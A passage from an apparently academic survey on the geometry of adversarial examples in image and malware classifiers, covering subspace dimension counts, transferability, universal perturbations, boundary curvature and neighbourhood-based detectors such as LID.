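| Convolutional, MNIST | GAAS | 15.18 | 2.24 |
| Malware detectors, DREBIN | Separate groups of features | 42 | 22 |

The second-order search uses the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient. It finds the best perturbation, then the best one orthogonal to it. For this test, Tramèr and colleagues replaced the source network's ReLU activations with smooth ones, because ReLU networks have no useful second derivatives. The loss curved so little that the second perturbation did not fool the network, so the count stopped at one, as it would for a single flat boundary.

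The convex search covers only the region around the image where a ReLU network is exactly linear. It found 47 directions for one input but averaged fewer than three, and its perturbations transferred poorly. For very similar networks, the count was 1, 2.58 or 44.28, depending on the search.

DREBIN is a dataset of Android apps for malware detection. The study reduced it to 1,000 binary features. Each perturbation changed a separate group of up to ten features, so the perturbations were orthogonal. Flipping ten features at random did not raise the error rate. Tramèr and colleagues did not check whether the altered malware would still work.

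A GAAS count of 44 is higher than a flat boundary would suggest. For a deeper version of the source network, the average distance to the boundary in the adversarial direction was 1.64, which would give (5/1.64)², or about 9 directions. Variation between images could explain the gap without any curvature. If half the images were 0.5 from the boundary and half were 2.78, the average distance would still be 1.64, but the counts would be 100 and 3, with an average above 50. GAAS did find more than 200 directions for the most vulnerable MNIST inputs. Bends in the boundary, several nearby rival classes and the difference between the two networks could also contribute.

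Tramèr and colleagues took the success of GAAS as further evidence that networks are too linear. The method relies on a single gradient, which supports that interpretation, but the average count alone gives little information about the boundary's shape.

### Random points in the span

Tramèr and colleagues drew random perturbations of length 5 from the span of the directions to test whether the region they enclose is adversarial throughout. For the fully connected networks, these perturbations fooled the source model in 99% of cases and the target model in 89%. For the convolutional networks, the figures were 80% and 63%.

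The paper does not say how the mixture weights were chosen or whether they could be negative, and these choices greatly affect how often the mixtures succeed. With a flat boundary between two classes at distance 1, a budget of 5 allows 25 orthogonal adversarial directions. If a perturbation crosses the boundary, its reverse leads away from it, so a draw that treats both signs alike can succeed at most half the time, and in this example would succeed only about 16% of the time. If the weights are all non-negative, every mixture succeeds, because their squares add up to 1 and their sum is therefore at least 1.

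The reported rates therefore suggest that the weights were positive, although with ten classes a backward step might also reach another class. The paper's discussion of the convex search also suggests positive weights, because it claims that every perturbation of length ε in the span is adversarial, and in a linear region this can be true only of positive mixtures.

Positive weights would also explain why mixtures transferred better than the directions themselves. In the convolutional test, only 15% of the directions (2.24 of 15.18) fooled the target, compared with 63% of the random points. A single direction out of 15 has a cosine of about 0.26 with the gradient. A mixture with random positive weights typically has a cosine of about 0.8, so it goes much farther past the boundary. If the weights were positive, the 99% figure applies to the region around the gradient, not the whole 44-dimensional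 subspace.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues later pointed out that adversarial perturbations do not form a subspace, because a subspace contains the zero perturbation, which leaves the input unchanged. They suggested picturing the perturbations as a cone whose dimension varies with ε.

### What clipping does to the angles

A perturbation can push some pixel values outside the valid range of 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues clipped these values on MNIST, setting negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Paiton and colleagues object that clipping changes the direction of a perturbation, and therefore the angles between perturbations.

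The perturbations (0.3, 0.3) and (−0.3, 0.3) are orthogonal. In an image with two pixels, 0 and 0.2, the second perturbation would make the first pixel negative, so clipping changes the perturbation to (0, 0.3), which is at 45 degrees to the other one. MNIST images are mostly black, so clipping affects many of their pixels. Paiton and colleagues examined the clipped GAAS vectors for 100 MNIST images and found no pair that was completely orthogonal. They concluded that the published dimensions are based on ill-defined subspaces.

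A pair at 89 degrees would also fail that test, so the size of the change matters. As a rough model, suppose that the perturbations look like independent noise and that four fifths of the pixels are black. Clipping then reduces the angle between two orthogonal perturbations to about 78 degrees, which is enough to remove the lemma's limit. In 784 dimensions, as many as 783 vectors can lie at 78 degrees to one another while each has a cosine of 0.46 with the gradient, whereas the lemma allows only four orthogonal vectors with that cosine.

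Counting linearly independent vectors instead would not help, because the misclassified region has full dimension. One can always find 784 linearly independent perturbations that end inside it, though they may be nearly parallel.

The objection therefore undermines all four GAAS counts on MNIST, including the 25 dimensions, as counts of orthogonal directions. It does not affect the lemma, the flat-boundary formula, or the DREBIN count, whose groups of features do not overlap. It also does not affect the distances between models' boundaries, described below, because they involve only one direction at a time. Paiton and colleagues avoid the problem in their greedy search by requiring valid pixels and orthogonal directions at the same time.

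### Counts when the gradient misleads

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues adapted GAAS to the l-infinity norm and applied it to ImageNet. Their construction gives k orthogonal perturbations, each changing every pixel value by ε. On average, each perturbation raises a linear loss by ε/√k times the sum of the absolute slopes. For a flat boundary, the number of orthogonal adversarial directions again grows with the square of the budget. They searched for up to 100 directions around each of 500 correctly classified images, with budgets of 4, 10 and 16 brightness levels out of 256. A naturally trained Inception v3 network had more than 50 adversarial directions for 30% of the images.

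Kurakin and other colleagues had earlier trained a second Inception v3 against a single-step attack. At budgets of 10 and above, the search found no adversarial direction in this model for about 80% of the images, but it found at least 90 directions for most of the rest.

Despite the zeros, the boundary was still within reach. The same single-step attack, computed on this network's own gradient, produced an error rate of 26.6%, and perturbations computed on a different network, Inception v4, produced 36.3%. Taking a random step before computing the gradient raised the error to 64.8%, within the same total budget of 16 levels. The loss had become sharply curved close to the images, so the gradient there no longer pointed towards the boundary, an effect called gradient masking. Because GAAS places all its directions around that gradient, it can miss a nearby boundary.

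### Distances between different models' boundaries

For transfer, what matters is whether two models' boundaries lie close together. Tramèr and colleagues compared a logistic regression, a support vector machine (SVM) and a neural network, on both MNIST and DREBIN. The first two are simpler kinds of classifier. From each test input, they followed three straight lines until the prediction changed:

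- towards the nearest test input of another class;
- towards an adversarial example;
- towards a random point of the input space that the model puts in a different class.

They did this for pairs of models along the same line and took the difference between the two distances.

The boundary was closest in the adversarial direction and farthest in the random one. For most pairs of models and directions, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the input to the first boundary. For example, the logistic regression's boundary on MNIST was about 4 away in the direction of the nearest input of another class, and the other models' boundaries were within 1 of it. The main exception was the SVM, for which the gaps were much larger along adversarial directions computed for it. Tramèr and colleagues attributed this to how their SVM handled several classes.

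For two neural networks on MNIST, the average distance to the source model's decision boundary in the adversarial direction was 1.64, and the average gap between the two models' boundaries was 0.32. The gap was 0.63 when the target model was adversarially trained. On average, a perturbation then needs a length of about 2.27 to cross both boundaries, which is less than half the budget of 5. Some inputs may need longer perturbations, but these averages explain why perturbations that go well past the source's boundary tend to transfer.

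They also suggest that the count of 24.87 depended on how the search worked. Suppose the source's boundary is flat and at distance 1, and the target's is parallel to it at distance 1.2. With a budget of 5, the 25 directions that just reach the source's boundary all fall short of the target's. A set of 17 directions lies closer to the gradient, so all 17 cross both boundaries. GAAS kept the set that worked best on the source, so it may have underestimated how many directions the two models share.

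### Data on which attacks do not transfer

Different models might have similar boundaries because of the data they are trained on. To test this, Tramèr and colleagues made perturbations without using any model. They trained four classifiers to tell the digits 3 and 7 apart, then moved each image a distance of 4 towards the other class, parallel to the line between the average 3 and the average 7. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic one, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. A direction taken from the data alone fooled all four on many images, as universal perturbations do.

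They also proved a limited version of this result. The shift fools a model on at least some inputs if the model's internal features roughly preserve the direction between the class averages and its final weights are aligned closely enough with that direction. The convolutional network did not meet the condition on features, yet it still misclassified 24% of the shifted images.

Two accurate but fragile models need not share adversarial examples, as Tramèr and colleagues showed by constructing a counterexample. On ordinary images of 3s and 7s, perturbations of length 4 transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time. They then altered two pixels near the centre of every image, allowing negative values. The two pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. Neither pixel is informative alone, but the sign of their product identifies the digit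 perfectly, as in the XOR pattern from logic.

A linear model cannot compute the product, so it classifies by the shape of the digit rather than the two pixels. A quadratic model can use the product. After training on the altered images, both models were still easy to fool. Ordinary gradient perturbations fooled the linear model, and changing the sign at the centre fooled the quadratic one. (The paper describes flipping the sign of both pixels, but that leaves the product unchanged, so only one should be flipped.) Neither attack worked on the other model, and fooling both required combining the two perturbations.

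This disproves the general claim, because both models were accurate and fragile on the same data. It doesn't show whether any natural data set contains such a pattern, a question Tramèr and colleagues raised themselves.

### Attacks on inputs and on internal representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, trained ten ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds. Using one to seven of the networks, they optimised a single perturbation to move 20 images from one class into a chosen target class. Perturbations of the input worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks not used in the optimisation as on those used.

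They then perturbed the networks' representations, the lists of numbers that a network's inner layers compute from an image. These attacks were just as successful on the networks they were made for, but they did not seem to transfer to other networks, apart from occasional weak success at the first layer tested.

A simple model explains the difference. Suppose one network computes f(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its representation of the input and w is a list of weights. A second network can use the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so both networks compute the same function and have the same decision boundary. Any perturbation of the input therefore changes both outputs by the same amount.

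Adding δ to the representation instead changes the first network's output by w·δ and the second's by w·Qδ. If Q is a random rotation, the best attack on the first network is as likely to help the second as to harm it. In a representation with 512 dimensions, its effect on the second network is typically about 4% of its effect on the first. Attacks on the representation transfer only if the two networks' representations are aligned. Gupta and colleagues got such attacks to transfer between vision-language models whose representations were similar enough.

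The classifier experiment is a fairly easy test of input-space transfer, because the networks differed only in their seeds and the perturbations could be large, with l-infinity limits from 0.25 to 1.0. If those limits apply to pixel values between 0 and 1, the largest allows any image to become any other. The experiment supports the view that separately trained networks have similar boundaries in input space, but it does not count the directions they share. Cox and Bunzel consider it infeasible at present to map the overlap between models' adversarial subspaces, and propose using the similarity of internal activations as a stand-in. The model with the matrix Q shows a weakness in that approach, since two networks can have identical boundaries even when their activations look quite different.

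## Directions shared by many images

Different images can share an adversarial direction, just as different networks can. A universal perturbation is a single vector v that changes the prediction for most images when added to them. Measurements around a single image cannot show whether one exists, because that depends on how the boundary near one image relates to the boundary near another.

### Building one perturbation for many images

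In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built vectors that each change a network's predictions for many images. Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training images one at a time. If adding v to an image doesn't change the prediction, the algorithm uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra step that moves the image across the boundary. It adds that step to v, then shortens v if it exceeds a fixed length. The algorithm repeats its passes through the set until adding v changes the prediction for a large enough share of the images.

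They computed v from 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per class, and tested it on the 50,000 validation images. With pixel values from 0 to 255, they limited v to an l2 length of 2,000 or an l-infinity length of 10. The average image has an l2 length of about 50,000 and an l-infinity length of about 250, so each limit is about 4% of the corresponding length. The table gives the share of validation images whose predicted label changed, whether or not the original prediction was correct.

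| Network | l2 limit of 2,000 | l-infinity limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

Random vectors of l2 length 2,000 fooled CaffeNet on only 10% of the images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that random noise would need a length of about 20,000 to fool it on most images. By the square-root law, the boundary is then roughly 50 away from a typical image, so the universal perturbation, with length 2,000, is about 40 times as long as the shortest perturbation for that image.

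At that length, v needs very little alignment with any one image's shortest direction. A vector of length 2,000 needs a cosine of only 1/40 with the shortest direction, an angle of 88.6 degrees, to cross a flat boundary at distance 50. By the lemma behind GAAS, one vector can have that cosine with 1,600 mutually orthogonal directions, so it could change the network's classification of 1,600 training images even if their shortest directions were all orthogonal to one another.

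The success on new images is much stronger evidence of shared directions. If the boundaries were unrelated, a vector fitted to the training images would fool new images no more often than random noise does. But the fooling rates on the validation images were within 2.4 percentage points of those on the training images. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation built from only 500 images, fewer than the number of classes, fooled more than 30% of the validation images.

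A network has many universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained five for GoogLeNet by shuffling the training images, and their pairwise cosines were at most 0.1. They also found that GoogLeNet assigned most of the fooled images to a few "dominant" labels, and suggested that these classes occupy large regions of the input space. The experiment doesn't measure the size of those regions, and a perturbation could also favour a label by raising its score in many images.

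### Comparing normals from different images

The shortest perturbation that moves an image to the decision boundary is perpendicular to the boundary at the point it reaches. Dividing this perturbation by its length gives a unit normal, which describes the boundary's orientation near that image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared these orientations across many validation images by stacking the normals as the columns of a matrix N and examining its singular values.

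The square of the first singular value is the largest total of squared cosines that any single direction can have with the columns. The square of the second is the largest total for any direction at right angles to the first, and so on. Since every column has length 1, the squares of all the singular values add up to the number of columns, n. The sum of the first m squares, divided by n, is therefore the average squared length of the normals' projections onto the best m-dimensional subspace. If the singular values fall quickly, a subspace with few dimensions contains most of the length of most normals.

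If three unit normals each lie at 10 degrees to the other two, the matrix with these normals as rows has singular values 1.72, 0.12 and 0.12. The direction of their average accounts for 99% of the sum of the squared singular values. If all three boundaries are flat and at distance 1, a step of length 1.005 in that direction crosses all three. If the normals are orthogonal instead, all three singular values are 1, and the shortest step that crosses all three boundaries has length √3, or about 1.73.

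Random unit vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, so a matrix with these vectors as columns has nearly equal singular values. For 1,000 such vectors in 150,000 dimensions, the singular values all lie between about 0.92 and 1.08, and the best 100-dimensional subspace captures only about 11% of the vectors' total squared length. For normals to CaffeNet's decision boundary near different images, the singular values fell much faster, which indicates that the normals share directions. In a linear classifier with two classes, all normals lie along the same line, so only one singular value is nonzero.

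However, reversing the direction of a normal doesn't change the singular values. If one of the three nearly parallel normals pointed the opposite way, the step that crosses the other two boundaries would lead away from the third. So even when the normals lie in a low-dimensional subspace, a single vector may not fool the network on most images.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this by drawing a random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular directions. It fooled nearly 38% of a separate set of images, compared with 10% for a vector drawn from the whole space and about 85% for the optimised perturbation. The 38% is close to what flat boundaries would give. If the normals lay entirely within the 100 dimensions, the random vector would typically move an image about 200 towards or away from its boundary, and would cross a boundary at distance 50 in about 40% of cases.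 The close match is partly luck, because boundary distances vary and the normals lie only partly in the subspace.

The test used different images from those that supplied the normals, so it supports a claim about ImageNet photographs in general, at least for CaffeNet, but not about the whole input space. The network has 499,500 pairwise boundaries, and one normal from each of the 50,000 validation images would sample at most about a tenth of them. Boundaries that few photographs lie near could have entirely different orientations.

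### A flat model and a curved model

In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) derived predictions from two models of the decision boundary. To keep the formulas short, they set the distance from each image to the boundary to 1.

In the flat model, the boundary near each image is a hyperplane, and the normals lie in or near a subspace of m dimensions. If v is a random vector from that subspace, its component along any one normal is typically ‖v‖/√m, and it is as likely to point away from the boundary as towards it. The model therefore predicts a universal direction, which fools an image if either x + v or x − v gets a different prediction. If the normals lie entirely within the subspace, there is a v of length at most

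√(e m) / δ, where e ≈ 2.718,

that fools all but a fraction δ of the images in this sense. The proof is an averaging argument. If random vectors fool 80% of images on average, at least one vector must fool 80% or more.

For m = 100 and δ = 0.2, the bound is 82 boundary distances. By direct calculation, 40 are enough, while the scale for random noise on an ImageNet input is about 390. In a linear classifier with L classes, every normal is the difference between two weight vectors, so m is at most L − 1. Universal perturbations are therefore short when there are far fewer classes than pixels.

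In deep networks, the normals typically need more dimensions than there are classes, which makes the bound large. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that the flat model explains only part of the vulnerability. But much shorter universal perturbations may still exist, so a large upper bound is not evidence against the model. The sign of v is a more serious difficulty because, with one flat boundary per image, random vectors that can take either sign fool at most half the images on average.

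The curved model does not have this limit. Its curvature is positive where the boundary bends around the image. Suppose the image is 1 from the boundary, and v is a direction at right angles to the shortest perturbation. Suppose also that, in the plane containing both, the class region around the image lies inside a disc of radius 10 that touches the boundary at the nearest point. The image is then 9 from the centre of the disc, so a path from the image along v crosses the boundary within √(10² − 9²), or about 4.4. The same is true along −v, whereas neither path would cross a flat boundary.

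Now suppose that an m-dimensional subspace contains mostly directions of this kind for nearly every image. Some vector in it then fools all but a fraction δ + β of the images, where β is the largest share of directions in the subspace that fail to bend enough around any one image. Its length is at most

1/√κ + √(2 ln(2/δ)) / (κ√m).

Here κ is half the disc's ordinary curvature, because the paper's quadratic approximation leaves out a factor of one half. The first term is roughly the sideways distance to the edge of the disc. The second allows for a random vector that points slightly away from the nearest boundary point. A disc of radius 10 has κ = 0.05, and the two terms add up to 9.4 when m = 100 and δ = 0.1.

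The curved model assumes only that the decision boundary curves around different images along the same tangent directions. The normals could point in completely different directions from image to image.

### Shared curvature in trained networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for such directions in a LeNet trained on CIFAR-10, using 100 of the training images. They used the second derivatives of F to estimate the boundary's curvature at the point nearest to each image. They then averaged the resulting matrices and kept the directions with the largest positive average curvature. On 1,000 validation images, the curvature in random directions from the subspace spanned by these directions was strongly positive on average, as long as the subspace was small.

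Random vectors from the subspace also worked as universal perturbations, fooling nearly 85% of validation images at a fifth of the length that random noise needs. The 2016 algorithm needed at least 2,000 training images to match this rate. Random vectors of the same length from the leading subspace of normals fooled fewer images.

If random noise must be about √3,072, or 55, boundary distances long to cross the boundary, these vectors were about 11 boundary distances long. In the disc example, a sideways step of that length crosses the boundary for any radius up to about 60 boundary distances, so the boundary only has to curve fairly gently.

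The 85% fooling rate for random vectors is well above the 50% limit for a single flat boundary. With ten classes, however, flat boundaries with different classes on opposite sides of an image could also exceed that limit, so the rate alone doesn't prove curvature. Cross-sections of the boundary support the curved model more directly. In planes containing the shortest perturbation and a universal one, the boundaries of both LeNet and CaffeNet curved strongly around the image. When a random direction replaced the universal one, the boundaries were nearly flat. The 2016 algorithm had found these curved directions without using curvature.

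Most principal curvatures near the images were close to zero. This fits Fawzi and colleagues' results on random subspaces, which showed that the boundary is flat on average but did not rule out a few sharply bent directions.

A subspace of curved directions may also explain why retraining helped so little. The 2016 study trained VGG-F for five more passes through the data, adding one of ten universal perturbations to about half the images. A new universal perturbation computed for the retrained network fooled 76.2% of validation images, down from 93.7% before retraining. After a second round of retraining, the rate was 80.0%. The network may have become less sensitive to the ten directions used in training while the boundary stayed curved near images along other directions. Different networks also share some of these directions, which is consistent with the finding that universal perturbations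 transfer between them.

### Directions that carry accuracy

In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) argued that the directions attackers exploit are the ones a network uses to recognise images, rather than flaws it could do without. For each class, they took images that the network assigned to other classes, found nearby points on the boundary with that class, and averaged the second derivatives there. This gave each class its own list of directions, ordered by curvature from strongly positive through nearly flat to strongly negative.

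Moving images along a class's most positively curved direction, forwards or backwards, raised that class's score until it exceeded the others. In one example, adding a faint diamond-striped pattern made a network classify a deer as a frog. The frog score followed almost the same curve for different starting images, shifted mainly up or down. Moving along negatively curved directions took images out of the class, while moving along nearly flat directions had almost no effect over a wide range. If particular directions belong to particular classes, universal perturbations should favour a few labels, as they did on GoogLeNet.

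Jetley and colleagues suggested that forward and backward steps have similar effects because a network must often ignore the sign of contrast. For example, it must recognize both a black bird and a white bird against a blue sky as birds. MNIST may be an exception, since its digits always have the same contrast.

For their projection experiment, they combined d directions per class into one subspace, removed every part of the image outside it, and measured the network's accuracy on what remained. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a fairly small number of the most curved directions often recovered most of the accuracy, while the flattest directions recovered little until the subspace became large. Training and test accuracy were nearly identical in the most curved directions and diverged only in the less important ones, which is evidence against the idea that overfitting causes the vulnerable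 directions.

The same subspaces contained a large part of the perturbations made by DeepFool, the fast gradient sign method and the universal algorithm. When Jetley and colleagues restricted DeepFool to one subspace at a time, it found short perturbations only in subspaces that also retained the recognisable content of the images. They obtained similar accuracy curves using the singular vectors of DeepFool perturbations instead of second derivatives. Strong slopes and strong curvature tend to occur in the same directions, so it is harder to attribute universal perturbations to curvature alone.

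Their tabulated figures come from a related test on AlexNet with 2,000 ImageNet images. They shrank each image, enlarged it again to 227 pixels per side, and passed it to the network. Shrinking removes fine detail and with it many input dimensions. They did the same to images with DeepFool perturbations, which were made for the original network and added at one, five and ten times their original length.

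| Reduced side length | Accuracy | Fooled, original length | Fooled, 5 times | Fooled, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (unchanged) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 89.25% | 95.65% |
| 120 | 51.75% | 36.15% | 82.95% | 92.90% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

Shrinking the images to 200 pixels lowered accuracy by two points and gave little real protection. It blocked two thirds of the DeepFool attacks, but DeepFool stops just past the boundary, so its perturbations fail if they lose even a little strength. At ten times their original length, still only about 2% of the length of the images, they again fooled the network on almost every image. Jetley and colleagues also found that attacks designed for the smaller images were as effective as before.

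The NeurIPS reviewers of *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) praised the projection experiments but raised doubts about what they imply. One reviewer asked how the argument fits with defences claimed to improve robustness with almost no loss of accuracy. Another objected that the paper does not explain why accuracy and vulnerability go together.

A linear classifier's prediction depends only on the component of the input along its weight vector w, so projecting inputs onto w preserves its accuracy, and the shortest attack also lies along w. Yet another classifier might be just as accurate and much harder to attack. Suppose that one class consists of the point (2, 0.1) and the other of (−2, −0.1). The classifiers F = x₁ + 10x₂ and F = x₁ are both perfectly accurate, but the boundary of the first is only 0.3 from each point, while the boundary of the second is 2 away.

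The projection experiment shows that the tested networks rely on their vulnerable directions, so blocking those directions after training reduces accuracy. It cannot show that every accurate network must be equally vulnerable.

### Learning a shared space from data

More recent methods learn the shared directions by optimising them over many images. *Linear Modeling of the Adversarial Noise Space* (Patracone, Anquetil and colleagues, 2024) introduced LIMANS, which learns a set of universal directions and combines them differently for each image. *Adversarial Dictionary Learning* also builds attacks from a dictionary of universal patterns. These methods give an attacker more freedom than a single universal perturbation but less than a search of the whole input space. Patracone and colleagues reported a high success rate and good transfer to other networks in experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

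A small learned subspace is evidence that images share adversarial directions only if it allows much shorter perturbations than a random subspace of the same dimension, on images not used to learn it. The comparison is needed because a small random subspace can also contain adversarial perturbations, as the square-root law shows.

Liu and Canu (2025), in *The data-driven transferable adversarial space*, used a greedy algorithm to learn an adversarial space on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They reported that a space learned on one network works for others, and that the space learned on an ordinary network is a subset of the one learned on a robust network. They inferred from this that the data distribution is the underlying cause of adversarial examples.

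In Tramèr and colleagues' experiment with the digits 3 and 7, shifting images along a direction computed from the data alone fooled four different classifiers, which suggests that shared directions can come from the data. But networks trained on the same images often have similar designs and training methods, which could also produce shared directions. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change the data while keeping the design and training fixed, and then do the reverse. On digits altered with two extra pixels, linear and quadratic models learned different vulnerable directions from the same images, so the data do not always determine the directions.

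## Neighbourhood statistics as a test for adversarial inputs

Most of the experiments so far start from a clean image and search for the nearest boundary. Two studies also compared the surroundings of adversarial images with those of clean ones. Researchers could learn about the misclassified regions from a reliable difference, and a detector could use it to reject adversarial inputs. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) measured distances to other images, while *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* (He, Li and Song, 2018) measured distances to the boundary.

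### Estimating dimension from nearest neighbours

Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by 2², and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2³. If data points are spread evenly, the number of neighbours within a given radius grows at the same rate, so we can estimate the dimension of the shape the points fill from that growth. This works even if the points lie on a thin sheet inside a space with many more dimensions.

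Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) applies this idea around a single point. Let P(r) be the probability that a randomly drawn data point lies within distance r. The LID at radius r is

r P′(r) / P(r),

and the LID of the point is the limit as r shrinks to zero. If P(r) is proportional to rᵐ, the formula gives exactly m.

Nobody knows P for real images, so Ma and colleagues estimated LID from the distances r₁, r₂, …, r_k to the k nearest neighbours in a sample. The maximum-likelihood estimator, which chooses the dimension that makes the observed distances most probable, is

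LID ≈ −k / [ln(r₁/r_k) + ln(r₂/r_k) + … + ln(r_k/r_k)].

For neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the logarithms are −1.39, −0.69, −0.29 and 0. They add up to −2.37, so the estimate is 4/2.37, or about 1.7. Multiplying every distance by ten would not change the estimate, because it depends only on their ratios. The estimate is high when the nearest neighbours are almost as far away as the k-th.

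A point can therefore get a high LID by moving away from the data. Suppose the point and its four neighbours lie on a flat sheet, and the point moves 4 units at right angles to it. The distances become 4.1, 4.5, 5.0 and 5.7, and the LID estimate rises from 1.7 to 5.9.

Ma and colleagues expected adversarial perturbations to have a similar effect. An attack can change every pixel and so push the image off the data manifold. The neighbours of an adversarial image may also come from several classes, which together span more dimensions than a single class.

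### The LID detector

Ma and colleagues computed LID at every layer of the network, including the input. At each layer, they treated an image's activations as a point and measured its distance to the activations of clean images in a random minibatch of 100. They used 20 neighbours for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 30 for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They counted 26 layers in the CIFAR-10 network, including the input, pooling, dropout and softmax, so each CIFAR-10 image had 26 LID values. They then trained a logistic regression on the LID values to separate adversarial images from clean ones and from images with random noise of the same length as the adversarial perturbation.

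They tested five attacks. FGM takes a single step along the gradient. BIM-a takes repeated steps and stops as soon as the prediction changes, while BIM-b always takes 50 steps. JSMA changes a few influential pixels, and Opt, Carlini and Wagner's attack, uses optimisation to search for a small perturbation. The table gives the detector's AUC, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen adversarial image above a randomly chosen image from the other group, and would be 50% for guessing.

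| Data set | FGM | BIM-a | BIM-b | JSMA | Opt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.89% | 99.60% | 99.83% | 92.24% | 99.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.38% | 82.51% | 99.78% | 95.87% | 98.94% |
| SVHN | 97.61% | 87.55% | 99.72% | 95.07% | 97.60% |

LID outperformed two earlier measures, and their combination, in all 15 cases. A detector trained only on FGM images from CIFAR-10 also detected the other four attacks, with AUCs from 82.30% to 93.32%. Ma and colleagues took this as a sign that the regions that different attacks reach have similar dimensional properties.

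They reported that adversarial images had significantly higher LID than clean ones, but the difference depended on the layer. For Opt on CIFAR-10, it appeared only in the fully connected layers near the output and was largest at the softmax. LID computed on the pixels, where the other studies measure the boundary, did not separate the two groups.

### Why LID does not count adversarial directions

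Ma et al. and Tramèr et al. both wrote about the dimension of adversarial subspaces, but Ma et al. measured local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), while Tramèr et al. counted orthogonal adversarial directions. With a perturbation budget of 5, moving a flat decision boundary from distance 1 to 2.5 cuts the number of these directions from 25 to 4. The LID of the pixels stays the same because it depends only on distances between images.

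LID measured in a hidden layer does depend on the network, but the decision boundary alone does not determine it. In the earlier example, two networks with identical boundaries had internal representations related by a matrix Q. If Q stretches some directions more than others, the two networks can give the same image different LID values.

An LID estimate can even exceed the number of dimensions in the space containing the data. The sheet in the example above could lie in three-dimensional space, where at most three directions can be mutually orthogonal, yet the estimate was 5.9.

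Ma and colleagues argued that the true LID of an adversarial image is the dimension of the adversarial region around it. But that region normally has full dimension, as does the correctly classified region around a clean image. Their estimator also takes all its neighbours from clean images, so it never samples the adversarial region. It describes how the representations of clean images are spaced around a point. (The word "dimension" has yet another meaning in Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, who estimate it for whole class regions.)

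LID is relevant to the decision boundary of a nearest-neighbour classifier. Such a classifier gives an input the label of the closest training example, so the spacing of the data determines where the boundary lies. Ma and colleagues cite a theorem by Amsaleg and colleagues showing that the perturbation needed to change the expected ranking of neighbours tends to zero as LID and the sample size grow. The theorem does not cover neural networks, whose boundaries also depend on their weights.

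### Boundary distances in random directions

He et al. moved from each clean or adversarial image along many random orthogonal directions until the prediction changed, and recorded the distance to the boundary and the new class. They used 1,000 directions for CIFAR-10. For MNIST they used all 784, following each one forwards and backwards. Any clipping to valid pixel values would mean the directions were no longer orthogonal, as happened with GAAS, but this matters less when the directions serve only as a random sample.

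The study by He and colleagues began with a defence by Cao and Gong called region classification, which classifies many randomly perturbed copies of an input and takes the majority label. With 100 copies per image, it gave the correct label for 95% of the adversarial images that a minimal-distortion attack produced on an ordinary MNIST network, and for 71% on CIFAR-10. He and colleagues then built OptMargin, an attack whose images keep their wrong label under small random changes. Region classification correctly labelled only 1% of these images on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10. The OptMargin images needed about twice as much distortion as the minimal-distortion images on MNIST, and 1.4 times as much on CIFAR-10.

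The distance measurements explain the difference. Around the minimal-distortion images, a small step in nearly every direction led back to the original class. OptMargin images were farther from decision boundaries, though not as far as clean images. He et al. also computed "purity", the share of directions that lead to the most common neighbouring class or classes. Purity was especially high around the minimal-distortion images, but it was much less effective at separating OptMargin images from clean ones.

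The boundary probably bends around these adversarial images, at least at the scale of the noise, which on MNIST was about 2.4 times as long as the average adversarial perturbation. If the boundary were a single flat surface, random noise would carry a point just past it back across slightly less than half the time. Most noisy copies would then keep the wrong label, which is inconsistent with the 95%.

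Distances to the decision boundary in random directions also predict the shortest distance poorly. After adversarial training on MNIST, the minimal-distortion attack needed perturbations about 20% longer, but the boundary came closer to clean images in random directions. On CIFAR-10, both distances grew.

On MNIST, no threshold on the minimum or median distance separated OptMargin images from clean ones, so Warren He and colleagues trained a small neural network to detect adversarial images from the sorted distances and the purity scores. After training on OptMargin images made for the ordinary MNIST network, the detector missed 7.2% of new OptMargin images and 0.6% of minimal-distortion ones, and wrongly flagged 9.6% of clean images. After training on minimal-distortion images instead, it missed 74.1% of OptMargin images. In the same test on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it missed 56.8%,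 although that test used only 100 examples.

### Detection when the attack changes

The LID detector had a similar weakness. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, varied the confidence setting of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which controls how far the wrong class's logit must exceed every other logit. Ma and colleagues had used a confidence of zero, which lets the attack stop just past the boundary. The table gives the share of adversarial images that the detector caught, first when it was trained on images made at the same confidence as the test images, then when it was trained on a mixture of all five settings.

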